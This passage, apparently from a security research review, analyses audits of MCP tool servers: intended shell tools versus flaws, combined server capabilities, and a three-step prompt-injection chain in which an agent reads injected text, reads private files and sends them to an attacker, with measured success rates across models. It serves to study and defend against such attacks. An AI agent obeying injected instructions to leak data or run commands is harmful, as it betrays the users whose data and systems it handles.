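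Counts of network access are too broad to show how many tools let the agent choose where requests go. Li and colleagues found network calls in 56% of servers, but many of those servers probably contact only one fixed service. An and colleagues put 37.6% of tools in a high-capability group that covers data transmission, command execution and file changes.

### Whether an intended shell tool counts as a finding

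Researchers disagree about what to do with tools like `run_command`. Sun and colleagues exclude any tool whose purpose is to run commands, because calling it is expected behaviour. A practical reason for this rule is that the developer has nothing to repair. Their list of flaws nevertheless includes a server called command-executor, presumably because they found a limit that its code failed to enforce.

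Alerts are also more informative when they exclude powers a server is meant to have. Sun and colleagues ran two other scanners on the 130 vulnerable servers and on 130 that two experts had checked and found free of such flaws. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 47 of the vulnerable servers and 56 of the clean ones, and Cisco's scanner flagged 35 and 32, so neither separated the two groups. Sun and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to legitimate powers, such as file or process access, that the scanners treated as threats. In An and colleagues' test, MCPSafetyScanner flagged only 0.5% of servers. Part of the difference may be due to Sun and colleagues converting the scanner's written report into a yes-or-no verdict.

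Cankurt likewise rejected alerts on tools that worked as intended, and argues that what matters for a browser server is whether the user trusts the agent with a browser. A shell tool may also give little extra power to a coding agent whose host already provides a shell.

By contrast, Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025), in *Threat Research*, a report from the company Backslash Security, illustrate their category of excessive permissions with a function that takes a command and runs it, much like `run_command`. They object that the function trusts whatever it receives. Among the thousands of local servers they examined, they found dozens that allow arbitrary commands, but they give no exact numbers, so a rate can't be calculated from their report. They also found hundreds of servers that accept connections from the whole local network, and several had both problems. Anyone on the same network could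 run commands on those servers without involving an agent, whether or not the developer meant the tool to be a shell.

An attacker who steers the agent through prompt injection can also get a shell more easily from `run_command` than from `branch_log`, which first needs a carefully written branch name.

It is also hard to distinguish intended power from flaws consistently. Cankurt counted a PostgreSQL server's tool for creating and running database functions as a genuine concern, along with a file search tool that could locate credentials. Cankurt didn't count the browser tool that runs JavaScript, though all three work as designed.

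TrendAI counts intended powers separately, in a class called "vulnerable by design". The class includes 101 cases of code injection, which TrendAI defines as running user-supplied code, as the developer specified. It also includes missing authentication, which TrendAI decided was not enough on its own to flag a server. That decision removed 3,573 servers and lowered the share with security issues from 60% to 23%.

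It is better to count flaws separately from what the tools let an agent do, because the two counts have different uses. Developers need a list of flaws to repair, and someone deciding whether to connect an agent needs to know what it could do if injected text took control of it, but a combined count hides both. A count of flaws alone, like VIPER-MCP's, also depends on what developers say their tools are for. The developer of `branch_log` could remove it from such a count without changing the code, by renaming the tool `run_git` and describing it as accepting any shell command.

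## Power that arises from combining tools

Most audits examine one server at a time, but an agent can use every server that its host connects. Its power is therefore the union of their capabilities. If C₁ is the set of capabilities on the first server, C₂ the set on the second, and so on, the agent has

C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ,

which contains everything that at least one server offers. The host's own tools belong in the union too. A coding assistant with a built-in shell can run commands before the user adds any server.

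The union of the individual tools' powers is a minimum estimate of what an agent can do with them, because two tools together can do something that neither does alone. For example, `git_add` and `git_diff_staged` together revealed the planted credential.

The protocol's design principles keep servers from seeing into one another, but their powers can still be combined. The model reads every server's results and writes the arguments for every call, so it can copy text from one server into a call to another. Zhao and colleagues name this as one of two root causes of the leaks they study. The other is that nothing limits a tool's rights to what the task requires.

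The host determines how much of the tools' combined power an agent can use without asking the user. Li and Gao describe hosts that ask the user to confirm each call by default but also offer automatic running, either for every tool on every configured server or only for the tools and servers the user selects. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 77.2% have controls for enabling and disabling servers or tools, but only 37.2% stop for approval before a tool runs. In the rest, the model can call any enabled tool without a prompt. The study includes only projects with at least 10 stars and counts each one once, so it doesn't show what share of users see a prompt.

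### Three steps to a leak

In the attack that Zhao and colleagues study, an agent reads outside text that contains an injected instruction, then reads private data, then sends that data to the attacker. Each step needs a tool in the matching role. Suppose one server searches posts on a social media site, another reads local files, and a third can only send email:

| Servers connected | What the agent can be made to do |
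|---|---|
| Posts and files | Open a private file, with no way to send it out |
| Posts and email | Send a message, with no private file in reach |
| Files and email | Nothing, because the attacker has no way to instruct the agent |
| All three | Send a private file to the attacker |

Three servers could each pass an audit on their own. A leak becomes possible only when a user connects all three, and it doesn't require a flaw in any of them.

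The order in which an agent uses its tools also matters. If it reads a private file and emails it before opening any outside text, it has only followed its user. Zhao and colleagues suggest that systems watch for risky transitions, such as a move from web retrieval to local files, and then ask for confirmation or stop. This could leave each tool available for ordinary work. A user can also break the chain by switching off any one role for a session.

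Some other harms need only two steps, because an agent that has read injected text can do damage by running commands or deleting records, without reading private data or sending anything. The researchers describe such attacks through command execution and file writing but leave measuring them to future work, so the counts below cover only leaks.

### A census of 1,360 servers

Zhao and colleagues counted how many public servers offer tools for the three steps. They took 784 servers from Pulse MCP, 310 from MCP Market and 266 from Awesome MCP Servers, a list on GitHub, with 12,230 tools in total. They kept only servers that run directly through `npx` or its Python counterpart, `uvx`. This made mass testing practical, but it left out remote services and most programs that a user has to compile.

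Their client started each server and requested its tool list, so the contracts came from running programs. A language model then read all of a server's tools together and wrote a short summary of each tool, its reasoning and any roles that applied. Three reviewers checked the results and settled disagreements by majority vote.

The reviewers upheld 85.5% of the model's labels (precision), and the model had found 98.0% of the labels they settled on (recall). Precision was lowest for tools that send data, at 81.1%. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the reviewers could see its summary and reasoning while they judged. The reviewers spent 21 seconds per tool on average.

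This step marked 5,666 tools (46%) as potentially risky. The researchers then tested whether those tools worked. For each suspected role, their program wrote a request that named the tool, and a keyboard and mouse simulator entered it into a host such as the code editor Cursor. Where they could, the researchers planted something recognisable, such as a controlled page to fetch or a fake secret to read or send. A language model read the chat logs and judged whether the tool had performed its role, and three reviewers checked those judgements too. The model's precision on these judgements was 95.1% and its recall 98.8%.

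The tests confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, on 370 servers (27.2%):

| Confirmed roles | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside content only | 472 | 121 |
| Reads private data only | 391 | 149 |
| Sends data out only | 180 | 89 |
| Takes in and reads | 9 | 2 |
| Reads and sends | 4 | 3 |
| Takes in and sends | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The server column adds up to 368 rather than 370, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Only two servers (0.15%) fill all three roles on their own. The 27.2% figure is the share of servers that could supply at least one step of a leak, including servers whose file reader works as intended.

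Both headline percentages are probably too low as measures of what the tools can do. Faulty labels explain little of the fall from 5,666 tools to 1,062, since removing the labels that reviewers rejected would still leave some 4,800 tools, about 40% of the collection. Most of the loss came from the tests, and the researchers don't report how many tools failed because they lacked the power and how many because they couldn't run properly. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to get, for example because the service required a credit card or a company account. Others needed a database, a cluster or a desktop program. Servers that need an account often hold private data or can send messages, so the tests probably missed tools in those two roles most often.

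The test for sending could also err the other way, by counting failed calls as successes. A call passed if its arguments contained the fake secret or other targeted data, even if the data never arrived anywhere. The reviewers looked at the returned results, so they may have caught some failed calls.

The study counts two servers with all three roles, which looks too low even by its own examples. One server for Microsoft 365, an office suite, completed a leak alone by reading an injected email, listing earlier mail and sending it. Another server must contain `execute-command`, which the researchers describe as able to perform every step. A Gmail server seems to be a third, because the researchers used its `read_mail` to take in outside text and its `send_mail` to send data, and anyone's inbox is private.

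As with the fetch tools, the researchers tested command tools only for the roles their descriptions suggested, so they may have missed some that can send data. They sorted 71 servers into a command execution category but confirmed a sending tool on only four. Any of the others that accepts arbitrary commands and has network access could upload a file. DesktopCommander, a server in this category, has ten confirmed tools, all for reading private data.

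The overlaps between roles are also smaller than chance would produce. If the roles were spread independently, about 15 servers would have both a confirmed tool for taking in content and one for reading private data, but the table has four. Specialisation could explain some of this, since a server that searches the web has little reason to open local files. But large servers tend to have tools of many kinds. In PolicyLayer's catalogue, 34 of the 70 servers with financial tools (49%) also have destructive ones, compared with 25% of all servers.

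### A vendor's risk figures for two to ten servers

The most widely repeated figures on combinations come from Pynt (2025), a company that sells security products for APIs and for MCP. It checked 281 configurations for sensitive capabilities, such as writing files, running code or calling a privileged API, and for whether they accepted input from untrusted sources, such as scraped web pages, email or Slack messages. It reported that 72% had at least one sensitive capability, 13% accepted untrusted input and 9% had both, a combination it called high risk.

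The definition requires only two traits, while the leak census requires three roles, so the definition fits attacks that run commands better than it fits leaks. Pynt describes one such attack, in which a crafted email reached an agent through an email tool and caused a code interpreter to run the attacker's code.

Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* describes the sample as popular "MCP setups" from public documentation and well-known agent frameworks, but Pynt elsewhere calls them servers or plugins. If some setups contained several servers, the 9% would not be the rate for a single server.

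Pynt also published the risk for larger sets: 36% for two servers, 52% for three and 92% for ten. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news summary of the research, gives 71% for five. It adds that Yosef didn't disclose the formula, but anyone can test the figures by assuming that a user picks servers independently and at random from the collection. Let *s* be the share with a sensitive capability, *u* the share that accepts untrusted input and *b* the share with both. The chance that a set of *n* servers contains both traits, on one server or on different ones, is

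1 − (1 − s)ⁿ − (1 − u)ⁿ + (1 − s − u + b)ⁿ.

The second term removes the sets with no sensitive capability, and the third removes those with no untrusted input. Together they remove sets with neither trait twice, so the last term adds them back once. With *s* = 72%, *u* = 13% and *b* = 9%, the share of servers with neither is 24%. For two servers, the formula gives 1 − 0.078 − 0.757 + 0.058, or about 22%, compared with Pynt's figure of 36%.

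Correlation between the choices of servers can't explain this gap. If each of three servers has a 13% chance of accepting untrusted input, the chance that at least one does is at most 3 × 13% = 39%, even if the choices are correlated. The published figure for three servers is 52%, so the calculation must have used different shares from the ones described.

The ten-server figure suggests what they were. For ten independent picks to include untrusted input 92% of the time, about 22% of servers must accept it, and 22% is the sum of 13% and 9%. This would fit if the three published shares were separate groups, with 72% having only a sensitive capability, 13% only untrusted input, 9% both and the remaining 6% neither. Then *s* is 81%, *u* is 22% and *b* is still 9%. The formula now reproduces every published figure:

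| Servers | Published | Shares as worded | Shares as separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 92% |

The match is too close to be a coincidence, but it contradicts Pynt's description. The company wrote that 72% had "at least one sensitive capability" and that the 9% "combined both above traits", which would place the 9% inside the other two groups. Either the description is wrong and the true shares are 81% and 22%, or the calculation counted the 9% twice and the risk for larger sets is much lower than published. Only the underlying data could show which. The match also suggests that Pynt calculated the figures for larger sets, although it wrote that 52% of three-server systems "were found to be at high risk".

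Neither column gives the chance of an attack. VentureBeat reported that ten plugins create a "92% probability of exploitation", which is close to the company's own wording, but 92% is the chance that a set of ten contains both traits. An attacker must still get text in front of the agent, and the agent must follow it. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of real tools and ran each one ten times in Cursor with automatic approval on. The private data reached the receiver in 36 of the 100 runs, and nine of the ten chains worked at least once. They also tested one chain with several models and hosts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each resisted in all 75 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75. The researchers used three fixed wordings, so an attacker who adapted the text might do better.

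In every column of the table, the risk rises fastest at the start and then levels off, because it can't pass 100%. VentureBeat also wrote that the threat grows exponentially with each server, which doesn't match this pattern.

The same method can be applied to the leak census with a third role added. Based on the confirmed counts, three servers picked at random from the 1,360 have about a 1% chance of covering all three roles, rising to 4% for five servers and 21% for ten. The ten-server figure is far below the 75% or 92% in the table because the census requires an extra step and a working test, and its second role is narrower. Only 11% of its servers have a confirmed tool for reading private data, whereas at least 72% of Pynt's sample has some sensitive capability.

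### Why installations are not random draws

PolicyLayer's estimate for sets of servers also assumes that the servers are picked at random. The company calls this an approximation and expects overlap between servers to lower the true figure slightly, but the error could be large and in either direction.

Suppose half the servers in a catalogue only take in outside text and the other half only run commands. A user who picked two at random would have a 50% chance of getting both kinds. The share of users with both kinds would be 100% if everyone chose one of each because the two work well together, and 0% if everyone chose two of the same kind. You cannot tell which case applies by counting the servers, because the catalogue is the same in all three.

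Many jobs call for tools in several roles, and in the leak census these roles cluster by type of server. Confirmed sending tools were most common on communication and email servers (20 of 54), tools for private data on development and testing servers (32 of 110), and tools for outside content on social media servers (10 of 36). Someone who wants an agent to read customer complaints, find the relevant code and answer by email will connect a server for each step, deliberately assembling the whole chain. Zhao and colleagues also found that related tools were easier to misuse together. The one chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection.

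Other choices of servers reduce the risk. A data analyst might connect three database servers and none that reads text from strangers. A fourth database server would then give the agent little new power, although the formulas treat every added server as a new chance of trouble.

If a few widely used servers read web pages and files, many installations will have both abilities, even if such servers are rare in the catalogue. Of the 370 servers with confirmed tools, 82 (22%) have at least 100 GitHub stars. The researchers don't give star counts for the other 990 servers, so it's unclear whether popular servers are more likely to supply a step in such a combination.

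The host's own tools may change the result more than any of these choices. Under Pynt's definition, untrusted input is the rarer trait, and almost any set of three servers includes a sensitive capability. If the host can read web pages itself, every set already has untrusted input and meets the definition if any server adds a sensitive capability. Taking the shares as worded, that is true of 72% of single servers and 92% of random pairs. If the host also has a shell, it has both traits without any server.

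A better estimate would start from the sets of servers that people actually connect. *MCP-Eco* extracted 9,200 server declarations from configuration files in public repositories and matched 5,975 of them to known servers, but it leaves open which servers appear together. An auditor could assign roles to each matched server, combine the roles of the servers in each file, and count the files that cover a whole chain. The third of declarations without a match would make that count too low. Wrong matches could make it too high or too low, and nobody has measured how accurate the matches are. A declared server may also never run. The auditor would also have to add the tools built into the host that reads each file, and find out whether the host asks the user before a call.
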